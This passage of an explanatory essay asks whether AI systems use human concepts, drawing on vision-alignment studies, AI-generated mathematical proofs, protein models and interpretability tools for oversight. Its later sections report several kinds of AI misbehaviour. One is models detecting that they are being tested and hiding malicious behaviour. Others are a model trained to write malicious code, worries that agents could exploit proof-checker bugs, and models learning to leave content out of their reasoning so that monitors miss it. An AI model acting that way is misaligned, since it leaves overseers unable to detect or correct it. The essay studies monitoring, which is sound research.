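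Some of the improvement may also have come from the teacher, which was a powerful model before the researchers adjusted it. Comparing students before and after training can't fully separate the effect of the teacher's general ability from that of the human judgements. There is better evidence that the human judgements changed how the models grouped things. When a student disagreed with a comparison model that lacked the human alignment, every participant sided with the student more often than with the other model.

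The method used to match a model to people can also affect how well it does on other tasks. In earlier work, one way of adjusting a model's representations matched people slightly better than another but did worse on other tasks. Muttenthaler and colleagues found almost no such trade-off with their own method. They still doubt that a perfect match is always desirable, because human judgements vary between cultures and contain mistakes and contradictions.

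Linsley and colleagues describe a different training method that rewards a classifier for using the same parts of a picture that people use. This made the models' decisions more like people's and improved their match with monkey neurons. Models can evidently learn to process images in a more human way, even though ordinary training no longer has this effect.

### Is more agreement always better?

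Models that partly match human judgements may perform worse than those that match them closely or hardly at all. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. The table shows average accuracy on difficult pictures for three sets of five models, grouped by one of the study's three measures of agreement.

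| Test pictures | Highest agreement | Near-average agreement | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most models | 60% | 10% | 31% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 62% | 39% | 51% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48% | 27% | 38% |

The same pattern appeared when models had to learn new categories from a few examples. The models closest to people did best, but those furthest from people generally beat those in the middle.

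Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted this with a mathematical argument. Suppose a teacher describes an object the student can't see by answering questions such as "Is it more like a cat or a car?" The student would have answered a fraction ε of these questions differently. On average, each answer then gives the student

1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of information. If the two never differ, each answer is worth one bit. If they differ on 10% of questions, an answer is worth 0.53 bits, so the student needs nearly twice as many. At 30%, the student needs more than eight times as many, and at 50% the answers are useless. But at 90% an answer is worth 0.53 bits again, because a student who knows this can reverse every answer.

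This argument may not explain the experimental result. In the theory, the worst case is agreement with people on exactly half of the questions, but the worst group in the experiment had close to the average agreement of the models tested, which is not necessarily half. A model with low agreement might also learn well because its representations are good in some other way, rather than because they are the reverse of people's. For example, all the models in the BEiT family had very low agreement but learned well from few examples. Still, the data show that a model can learn well without matching people, and that a small increase in agreement might not help.

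The relationship also depended on the subject. Agreement measured on pictures of natural objects predicted learning less well for pictures of clothing and still less well for handwritten digits. Sucholutsky and Griffiths add that for problems such as protein folding and drug design, a model should match the physical laws involved rather than people.

### Making a model decide through named concepts

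Training on similarity judgements does not specify which variables a model uses internally. A concept bottleneck model is much more constrained. Its first part turns a picture into scores for a list of named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape. Its second part predicts the species from those scores alone. A person can read the scores, correct a wrong one and see whether the answer changes.

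Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tested this design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). An ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of photographs of 200 bird species. A bottleneck model with 112 concepts misidentified 19.9% when its two parts were trained together, and about 24% when they were trained separately. But the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy in grading arthritis from knee X-rays, where the concepts were signs that doctors use for this purpose, such as bone spurs. Any loss of accuracy therefore depends partly on how well the named concepts cover what the task requires.

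The names can also be misleading. A unit called "red wings" usually gives a score between 0 and 1, and the exact score can carry information unrelated to whether the wings are red. If two species both have red wings but the unit gives one about 0.9 and the other about 0.8, the second part can use that difference to tell them apart. Researchers call this leakage. When both parts train together, training rewards leakage whenever it makes the final answer more accurate.

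Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They trained one unit to detect whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and another to detect whether it was a 5. A second model could use the units' scores to tell odd digits from even ones better than chance, even among digits that were neither 4 nor 5. It could not have done so for those digits if the scores had contained only information about whether a digit was a 4 or a 5.

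Limiting each unit to a yes-or-no value reduces leakage, but it can lower accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. Developers could add concepts, but someone has to think of them and label examples. The design is therefore least suitable where a model's main advantage would come from concepts nobody has yet.

### Does a match help outside vision?

The evidence is weaker for language models. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained language models to predict people's brain activity badly while keeping their ability to predict text. The models got worse at linguistic tasks, especially those involving meaning and grammar. The paper concludes that matching the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. But a reader's brain activity presumably reflects the text's meaning and grammar, so removing whatever predicts that activity could damage a model's language skills even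 if resembling a brain had no value in itself.

Training language models to match brains more closely has helped less consistently. López-Cardona and colleagues report that speech models became better at tasks involving meaning without losing their ability to process speech. In text models, the training improved the match with brains only slightly or inconsistently. Text models already learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they may have less to gain. The same seemed true of the large language models that chose among everyday actions.

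Training vision models to match people has clearly helped where people already do well and ordinary training leaves out something they know. The measured losses are modest, such as two to seven percentage points of accuracy in classifying birds. But people chose the categories and supplied the correct answers in nearly all these tests, which makes human concepts look better than they would in a field where people do badly. Linsley and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar strategies of accurate vision models may be highly valuable in analysing biomedical images. Requiring models to use only what people notice could reduce accuracy much more there than it does with birds.

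## What AI systems that outperform people have used

Systems that outperform every human expert are a better test of how useful new concepts are, because people don't already have the right answers. But a system can win without new concepts. In 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching far more positions than a person could. It judged those positions mostly by features that people had chosen, such as the safety of the king. AlphaZero, a later program that taught itself chess, did develop ideas that were new to grandmasters. The most important recent case is mathematics, where AI systems solved several famous problems in 2026.

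### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI system, Claude, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and made the proof public on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns prime numbers. As Yates explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), nobody can predict the next prime from the ones before it, but mathematicians can predict how common primes should be on average. The hypothesis implies that the primes never stray far from this average.

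Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean and no paper explaining them. A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, confirmed in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof is correct. Nobody has read all of it, and Alpöge says he released it before he had mastered much of the mathematics involved.

Some of its ingredients are known. The first is a link between primes and the zeta function, which takes a complex number and returns another. The hypothesis says that all the zeros of this function have real part ½, apart from some well-understood ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of a prime p, and zero otherwise. Then

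Λ(1) + Λ(2) + … + Λ(X) = X − Σ X^ρ/ρ + small terms

where Σ adds up one term for each zero ρ with real part between 0 and 1. The left-hand side is about 7.8 when X is 10 and about 94.0 when X is 100, so it stays fairly close to X.

A zero with real part β adds an error that grows like X^β. When X is 10^20, that is about ten billion for a real part of 0.5 and a trillion for 0.6. A proof that the error never grows much faster than the square root of X would therefore also prove that no zero has a real part above ½. The zeros come in pairs whose real parts add up to 1, so none could have a real part below ½ either. Alpöge and Claude used a weighted version of this sum.

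To control the sum, they adapted a method that Sergei Stepanov invented around 1969 for a simpler, related problem. Stepanov put an upper limit on the number of points on a curve by constructing a function with a repeated zero at each one. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at each point, there can be at most 100 points. Mathematicians recognize repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

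Claude suggested getting around this with theta lifts, an established technique that turns one highly symmetrical function, called an automorphic form, into another with different symmetries. Each lift would have the same effect as one more repeated zero. For a sum up to X, Claude proposed a chain of about √X lifts, or about a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge expected the suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

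The proof also draws on much larger theories. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao reported an initial analysis suggesting that the proof uses the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands programme. This programme connects automorphic forms with Galois representations, which use matrices to describe the symmetries among the solutions of polynomial equations.

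### New combinations or new concepts?

Theta lifts, Stepanov's method and Galois representations are all decades old. The new ideas Alpöge has described are ways of combining them. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects early reactions from number theorists, who also emphasize how much existing mathematics the proof uses. Filippo Nuccio said that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano discussed what its new ideas might make possible.

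An earlier result fits this pattern. In August 2026, someone asked Claude to prove the hypothesis, and it instead found a weaker result about the zeros. Anthropic described this as extending the reach of mathematicians' own ideas.

In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure how widely the proof ranges across mathematics. He recalls Tao saying in March 2026 that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians can tell so far, the proof needed no new type of mathematics. He compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's. Every theorem already follows from the axioms, so finding a proof means searching a vast tree of possible arguments, and a system that has learned from every field's literature can search across all those fields at once.

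With Claude's help, Zador grouped about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields and assigned the steps of five Lean proofs to those fields. The Riemann proof covered an effective 12 fields, a count that gives less weight to fields with few steps. When one of its steps used another, the two belonged to different fields 29% of the time. Both figures were higher than for the other four proofs, which were OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations and three that people had found, including the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

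These figures are rough. Zador says that he is not a mathematician and that programs generated the whole analysis. The programs sorted each file by its name and the names of the results inside it, and they sorted two of the comparison proofs more crudely than the rest. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a separate interactive map, used another automatic method to assign files to fields. Those assignments matched a language model's reading of the same files only about half the time.

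Even a perfect count of this kind could not detect a new concept, because it assigns every step to an existing field. If a thousand files relied on an idea that no mathematician had had, the program would assign them to whichever field had the most similar names. A better method would be to look for new definitions that many later steps use and then ask specialists whether they recognize them.

The proof may also still contain unfamiliar concepts. The first ideas people extract from it will tend to be those easiest to put into existing terms. The evidence so far supports the view that Claude succeeded through breadth and persistence, but most of the proof remains unexplored.

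### Three reasons why a proof can be unreadable

A proof could be too long for people to read even if every line were simple. The AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take more than sixteen years. Alpöge first said that a written version came to over 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later admitted this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000. He also bet that most of the proof would turn out to be unnecessary.

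**Breadth** is another obstacle, because a specialist might follow any single part, but no one person knows all the fields involved. Alpöge has said he has little mastery of some of the automorphic forms in his own proof. Mathematicians can divide up the work, as they did for the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof no single person fully understands.

The third obstacle could be **unfamiliar concepts**, which people would have to learn before they could read the proof, even with more time and a larger team. Of the three obstacles, only this one bears directly on whether an AI system should share human concepts. Length and breadth already explain why nobody can read the Riemann proof, so the fact that nobody can read it is weak evidence that it uses unfamiliar concepts.

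A second proof, released on the same day, shows that these obstacles can occur separately. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used AI to prove that the speed of a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can become infinite in a finite time, even without an outside force. Tao calls their paper technically readable and its strategy broadly clear. Alpöge and Buckmaster found an approximate solution numerically, then proved that an exact one lies nearby. Mathematicians had expected this approach might work. The paper still needs a lot of rewriting, but its readers already have the concepts needed to understand it.

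### Digesting a proof

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who promotes the use of Lean, has said that nobody yet knows why the Riemann hypothesis is true. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede raise this as an objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They want proofs to be intelligible and shareable as well as valid. For most of history, people who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true. Others could check the argument for themselves, at least in principle, whereas people who accept the Riemann proof today are trusting computer programs.

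The number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, agrees in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026) that understanding is the goal. But he rejects another mathematician's complaint that it was outrageous for Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand, and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown it away. Calegari writes that a proof once required an author who understood it, but that proof and understanding are now separate. He compares Alpöge to someone who has found a book containing a proof, which everyone can now try to read.

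This disagreement is partly about the word "proof". Both sides agree that understanding matters, and the checks leave no serious doubt that the theorem is true. The two sides differ over how much mathematicians have gained before anyone can explain why the theorem is true.

Tao treats understanding as a matter of degree. He ranked three AI-assisted results of 20 November by how "digested" they were. A human-readable proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, came first, followed by the Navier–Stokes proof and then the Riemann proof. Digesting a proof means extracting its strategy, removing what it doesn't need and writing it up so that others can use it. That work has started on the Riemann proof. Another reader has tried to match the steps Alpöge described to names in the Lean files. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that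 hundreds of mathematicians attended a lecture on the proof in Cambridge on 1 December. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects digesting the proof to take years.

People can come to understand an AI system's work much faster. In October 2026, an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has *n* variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false or C is true". The task is to decide whether any assignment meets all the conditions. There are 2^*n* assignments, or about 10^30 for a hundred variables. The hypothesis said that even the best method must take at least 2^(δ*n*) steps for some fixed δ above zero. The system found a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*.

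This refutation also came with a Lean proof, but the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Simplifying the proof may have been easier because the result was an algorithm, which people can describe separately from the proof that it works. An AI system's first proof can evidently be much more complicated than the result requires.

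However, a simpler proof isn't necessarily a translation of the original. People may have found their own route to the same result, leaving some of the machine's concepts unexplained. Two versions of a proof can also differ when an AI system supplies both. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. A reader could fully understand the written proof and still not know how the Lean proof works.

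Some mathematicians fear that nobody will digest AI-generated proofs. Shortly before OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, Tao (2026) pointed out that the problem had little direct practical importance, because engineers already simulate fluids well. Its value lay largely in the ideas that people would develop while solving it, and an AI-generated solution could spoil it as a source of further advances. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians are severely misaligned. As one remedy, *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving good explanations the kind of academic credit that new proofs receive.

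Cohn argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that understanding also has practical value, because people who lack it can't work out what they need to know. If so, letting AI systems use their own concepts and checking only their answers could make people gradually worse at choosing questions, and correct answers could hide the decline.

### Checking a result without sharing its concepts

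With a Lean proof, people can check a result without understanding how a machine reached it. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, regardless of whether the step is natural or bizarre. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independently written checker accepted the entire proof in under 28 minutes.

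The checking programs can have bugs, and during 2026 people worried that AI agents might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not seen an agent do this unless someone told it to. He still wrote a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. People ran several checkers, including this one, on the Riemann proof.

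No program can confirm that a theorem means what people intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by Buzzard, illustrates this with a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem. It says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3,

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

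Lean would at least have rejected any proof of that false statement. Mistakes that make a theorem too weak are more dangerous, because the weaker theorem may have a valid proof, which Lean would accept. OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematics papers included Lean code for 290 theorems. In about 38 of these cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to settle a question that had been open since 1960, but its code proved only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the full result, but someone who read only "checked in Lean" could easily have thought it did.

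The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it carefully. Alpöge's proof also covers a family of related functions, and he and Claude had to supply the statements for these. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty-odd lines that a person has to read. The statements concern zeros whose real part is strictly greater than 0. If the condition were "at least 0", one of the statements would be false, because some of these functions have a column of zeros with real part exactly 0.

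The amount people have to read depends much more on the concepts in the statement than on the length of the proof. Anthropic reports that Claude ran largely on its own for eleven days to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal. The finished code had 13 million lines. By contrast, stating the classification of finite simple groups takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, because the statement has to describe many complicated groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully.

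Mathematics therefore supports a limited form of the view that AI systems should form their own concepts. The system can use any concepts in the proof, provided that people understand the ones in the theorem. This works because mathematicians can state exactly what they want, and a program can check every step. Few other goals can be stated and checked this way. Nobody can define "keep this patient healthy" in twenty lines of Lean, and the AI that guarded a diamond in a vault was difficult to supervise because people could not state "the diamond is still there" in the AI's concepts.

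### Protein and genome models

Biologists can check predictions by experiment, although they have no equivalent of Lean. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. In a 2020 competition, the organizers compared its predictions with shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published, so they could score it without knowing what concepts it used. Many of the predictions were about as accurate as the measurements.

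In *InterPLM* (2024), Elana Simon and James Zou looked for concepts inside ESM-2, a related kind of system called a protein language model. It learns by filling in missing amino acids in natural sequences. They used sparse autoencoders, the method that did well on Kirchner's artificial data, to extract 10,240 features from each layer, then compared the features with Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts record what is known about each part of a protein.

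Simon and Zou found up to 2,548 features per layer of a protein model that matched known biological concepts, such as places where a protein binds to another molecule. The model had learned these from protein sequences, without seeing experts' descriptions. When Simon and Zou examined single neurons, they found at most 46 matches per layer. The model therefore overlapped with human biology much more than they could have seen from its individual neurons.

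The features could also be used to correct human records. One feature usually responded to a short pattern called the Nudix box, but it was active on a protein whose Swiss-Prot entry didn't mention the pattern. Another database did list the pattern for that protein. The model and biologists had the same concept here, and the mismatch came from the incomplete Swiss-Prot entry.

Even impressive predictions may rest on a familiar concept. Biologists had long known that when two amino acids touch in a folded protein, they often change together as the protein evolves. *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that the model ESM-2 predicts which parts of a protein touch largely by storing such patterns. The model doesn't seem to have learned a new theory of how proteins fold. As with the Riemann proof, much of the AI's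 advantage may come from applying known ideas on a scale no person could manage.

Genome models also overlap with human concepts. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and its collaborators, learned to predict the next letter of DNA by training on about nine trillion letters. Its developers found features in the model for the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, sites where proteins attach to DNA, and viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. The viral feature was also active on CRISPR spacers, short pieces of DNA that bacteria copy from viruses and use to recognize them later.

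Even in the best-matched layers, about three-quarters of the ESM-2 features matched nothing on Simon and Zou's list. These shouldn't all be counted as unfamiliar concepts, because some probably track things that biologists know about but Swiss-Prot doesn't record. Others may be by-products of the autoencoder, which can split one concept into several features or merge parts of different ones. Simon and Zou also had a language model describe what made some features active, and its descriptions often predicted where else they would be active, even when the features had no match in the database.

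Some of the unmatched features could still represent something new to biology. Biologists worked out only in 2005 that CRISPR spacers, which are short fragments of bacterial DNA, come from viruses. If a model with Evo 2's viral feature had existed in 2000, researchers would have seen the feature respond to both viruses and these fragments, and might have dismissed the second response as a mistake. Biologists could investigate an unmatched feature today by collecting the sequences that activate it and testing in the laboratory whether they share a function.

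## Reading a model's concepts for oversight

People who supervise an AI agent with access to a hospital's records may have only seconds to decide whether to stop it, so they have to recognize what it is doing as it acts. This is another reason to want AI systems to share human concepts. Biologists, by contrast, can spend years working out what a feature in a protein model means when it matches no known concept.

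### People can watch for what they can name

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The monitor is often another AI model, which reads the system's actions and any written reasoning. Someone has to tell the monitor what to look for, such as mistakes or unauthorized actions.

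Suppose an AI agent is about to steal a password. If its internal activity includes something close to the human concept of a password, researchers can find that activity and set up an alert for it. If the agent instead groups strings of characters in a way that has no human name, researchers could have full access to its activity and still not recognize the plan.

Pierucci and colleagues point out that safety tests rely on human categories such as deception, power seeking and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). A model's behaviour may fit one of these categories even though the variables that produce it are organized differently. An alarm on a "deception" feature might then detect some deceptive acts and miss others.

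But people can sometimes watch for things they can't name. A program could learn which patterns of activity came before harm in past incidents and raise an alarm when one recurs, even if nobody knew what the pattern meant. People would still have to recognize the past incidents as harmful, and they couldn't tell from the alarm what the agent was about to do. Shared concepts are therefore most useful for catching kinds of harm that haven't happened yet.

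### Familiar concepts and self-taught arithmetic

Researchers have found many human categories inside language models. Pierucci and colleagues list sentiment, truth, places, dates, grammatical number and political perspective, among others. Researchers often look for these categories with a probe. To build one for truth, they record a model's activations on sentences that people have labelled true or false, then fit a simple formula that separates the two groups. If the formula also works on new sentences, the activations contain information about truth.

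John Hewitt and Christopher Manning did something similar for grammar in 2019. They found a way to transform a model's representations of words so that the distance between two words reflected how many steps apart they were in the sentence's grammatical tree. The models had learned by predicting words, without being trained on such trees.

Language models also do arithmetic by methods nobody taught them. Pierucci and colleagues cite a study of models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and use it to calculate. Seven evenly spaced days are about 51.4 degrees apart, so if Monday is at 0 degrees, Saturday is at about 257. Moving on two days adds about 103 degrees, which makes 360 and leads back to Monday.

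Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out a method of this kind in detail in 2023. They trained a small network to do clock arithmetic with 113 hours instead of 12. The network turned each number into the sines and cosines of several angles, then combined them with rules such as

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* × cos *b* − sin *a* × sin *b*

Few people would think of adding whole numbers the way the network did, but the formula it used is in school trigonometry books.

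Larger models can use messier methods. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the answer's approximate size, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. Schools don't teach addition this way, but the method is easy to explain.

These cases support requiring that a model's concepts be translatable into human ones more than requiring that they match. But they are the cases researchers managed to explain, often in small networks or on simple problems, so they can't show how much of a large model would be this easy to understand.

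### Turning activity into text and back

Someone has to choose a concept before building a probe for it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need this choice. It uses two language models. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation from the model under study and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces an estimate of the activation, which can then be compared with the original.

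Nobody supplies the right descriptions. Training rewards the pair when the reproduced activation is close to the original. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the reward, after scaling all activations to the same length, as

reward = −2 × (1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the original and the reproduction. A perfect reproduction scores 0. One that is 60 degrees off scores −1, and one at a right angle scores −2.

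This reward alone might lead the two models to develop a private code. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a penalty for descriptions that the reconstructor can use but a person can't understand. As the paper's title suggests, a description could also identify an activation without explaining it, just as a postcode identifies a street without describing its houses.

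Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions read as plausible interpretations and became more informative during training. It is harder to say how accurately an activation can be reconstructed from its description. Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports about 0.8 for a version that reads the activations at twelve consecutive positions in a text and reconstructs the last one.

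Some of that 0.8 may come from copying. This version's descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) from the text the model was reading, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor trained on only the last twelve tokens of the text, without a description, scored 0.64, so the descriptions recovered a little under half of what those tokens left unexplained. The researchers don't consider the copying a major problem at present, because this version did about as well as the standard one on most of their other tests.

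The missing fifth could be noise or ordinary detail that would take too many words to describe, but it could also include distinctions that English has no words for. The score doesn't distinguish between these possibilities but, unlike a list of successfully labelled features, it measures how much remains to be explained.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* found that an autoencoder trained for one model works nearly as well on lightly retrained versions of it. Developers could therefore keep using the same autoencoder to oversee a model as they make small updates to it.

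### What a model is ready to say

People can't put most of what their brains do into words. They can say which ingredients they plan to buy, but not how they keep their balance. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a similar division inside language models.

They wanted to find activity that makes a model more likely to say a particular word, either now or later. To do this, they calculated how a tiny change in the activity at one layer would affect the activity at the last layer, from which the model chooses its words. The effect of one change on another is a grid of numbers called a Jacobian. They averaged it over all later positions in the text and over 1,000 prompts:

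J = average of (change in final activity ÷ change in earlier activity)

Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that activation tends to make the model say. J is averaged across prompts because in any one prompt, an activation may lead to a word for reasons specific to that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the Jacobian lens. They use the term "J-space" for the activity that a few of the lens's word directions can account for.

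The lens can show steps that a model never writes down. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, gives an example in which a model called Qwen was asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Qwen answered correctly without writing any reasoning, and the lens is meant to reveal hidden steps such as "spider". When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. On other prompts, it showed that the model had detected a bug in some code and identified what a protein does from its sequence.

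During safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words like "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognized the test. Removing the activity behind these words could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

To find out what the J-space does, the researchers suppressed it. The model could still write fluently, understand its input and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Hugging Face's *J-Space* discusses a case where a model seems to use the same fact about Spanish by two routes, one for ordinary language processing and one for reporting the fact and reasoning with it. The intervention disrupted only the second route.

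This is encouraging because a harmful plan is more likely to need complex reasoning than fluent grammar, and monitors have a better chance of catching such plans if complex reasoning depends on activity that people can put into words. However, most of the model's features lie outside the J-space. The lens is also unreliable in roughly the first third of the layers, and its basic form finds only single-token concepts. Because it can only return words, it would never find a concept that has no word.

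### Do researchers find human concepts because they look for them?

Pierucci and colleagues argue that this is a problem for the whole field. They compare it to the question, attributed to the physicist Enrico Fermi, of why nobody has seen any aliens if the galaxy has room for so many. A neural network could organize information in an enormous number of ways, yet researchers keep finding concepts they already had. Models may contain few unfamiliar concepts, or researchers may have searched mostly where familiar ones would be.

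Probes need labels from people. Another method starts with a personality trait described in words and looks for the model activity that goes with it. Sparse autoencoders find features without labels, but researchers usually judge the autoencoders by whether the features make sense to people. Natural language autoencoders don't need a list of concepts either, but their output has to be in English, and their training penalizes descriptions that people can't read.

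The criticism is fair, but it doesn't undermine the evidence for the familiar concepts that researchers have found. For example, the direction for refusing requests affects whether a model refuses, regardless of what the researchers were looking for. A biased search can show that a model has some human concepts, but not what share of its concepts they make up.

Evidence suggests that much of what the search misses affects the model's output. In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the activations with the autoencoder's version, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The autoencoder had lost information that GPT-4 was using. Some of that information may have represented unfamiliar concepts, but the autoencoder may also have captured familiar ones imprecisely.

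The counting argument can't fill this gap, because it is about all possible distinctions rather than the ones a model uses. Researchers need to find an unfamiliar concept in a model to show that it has one.

### A test for concepts nobody can describe

Pierucci and colleagues propose starting from the model's activity and leaving its meaning until later. A candidate should meet three conditions:

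- Researchers can find the same structure repeatedly, across different prompts and datasets.
- Altering it changes the model's computation or behaviour in a specific and repeatable way.
- Attempts to describe it in human terms give weak or inconsistent answers, even though the structure itself stays stable.

The second condition needs careful controls, because any large disturbance can change what a model writes. Researchers should compare the effects of the change with those of random changes of the same size. They should also choose the candidate and its expected effects using one set of data, then test them on another. Otherwise, a search through thousands of structures and effects is bound to turn up a few striking pairs by chance.

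The effect doesn't have to mean anything to people, as long as they can measure it. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a structure that makes the first and fifteenth words of a reply more likely to both contain the letter "a". In another of their examples, researchers gradually move a model's activity from its representation of love to its representation of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A halfway point always exists, but it would be interesting only if the model used it, for example if moving through it changed the model's writing in the same way every time.

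Being easy to describe doesn't show that a feature matters, either. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which sparse autoencoder features matched understandable properties of the input but had little effect on the model's computation. Requiring evidence that a feature affects the computation therefore guards against false discoveries of familiar concepts as well as unfamiliar ones.

The third condition is the weakest, because people may fail to describe a structure for uninteresting reasons. It could be a mixture of several ordinary concepts, or the right specialist may not have looked at it. Evo 2's viral feature, for example, might have passed the test in 2000, before biologists knew where CRISPR spacers come from. So the test can find concepts that people don't yet understand, but passing it wouldn't prove that a concept is untranslatable.

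Nobody has shown that a real model contains a structure that meets all three conditions. Pierucci and colleagues' examples are hypothetical. Few researchers have looked in this way, so the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that there are none.

A confirmed case would be useful to overseers even before anyone understood the structure involved. They could learn what tends to follow when the structure is active and suppress it if necessary.

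### Reasoning in writing

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this gives people an unusual opportunity to read the reasoning for signs that a system intends to misbehave. They also warn that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that the opportunity may not last.

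Written reasoning works as a shared medium only if the model needs it to solve the problem and can't easily control what it reveals. Otherwise, the model could solve the problem without writing its steps down, or leave out whatever a monitor is looking for.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had reassuringly little control over their chains of thought. But Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro controlled its chain of thought better than any current model. Nobody noticed this when the model came out because the test for this ability didn't exist yet.

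By the end of the year the outlook was worse. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The full study by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote down no working when it solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous limit for problems solved this way was about 6 minutes.

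The same report says recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though this is hard for them to sustain over tens of thousands of words. The models had explicit instructions to do this, so the result shows what they can do rather than how often they do it in ordinary use.

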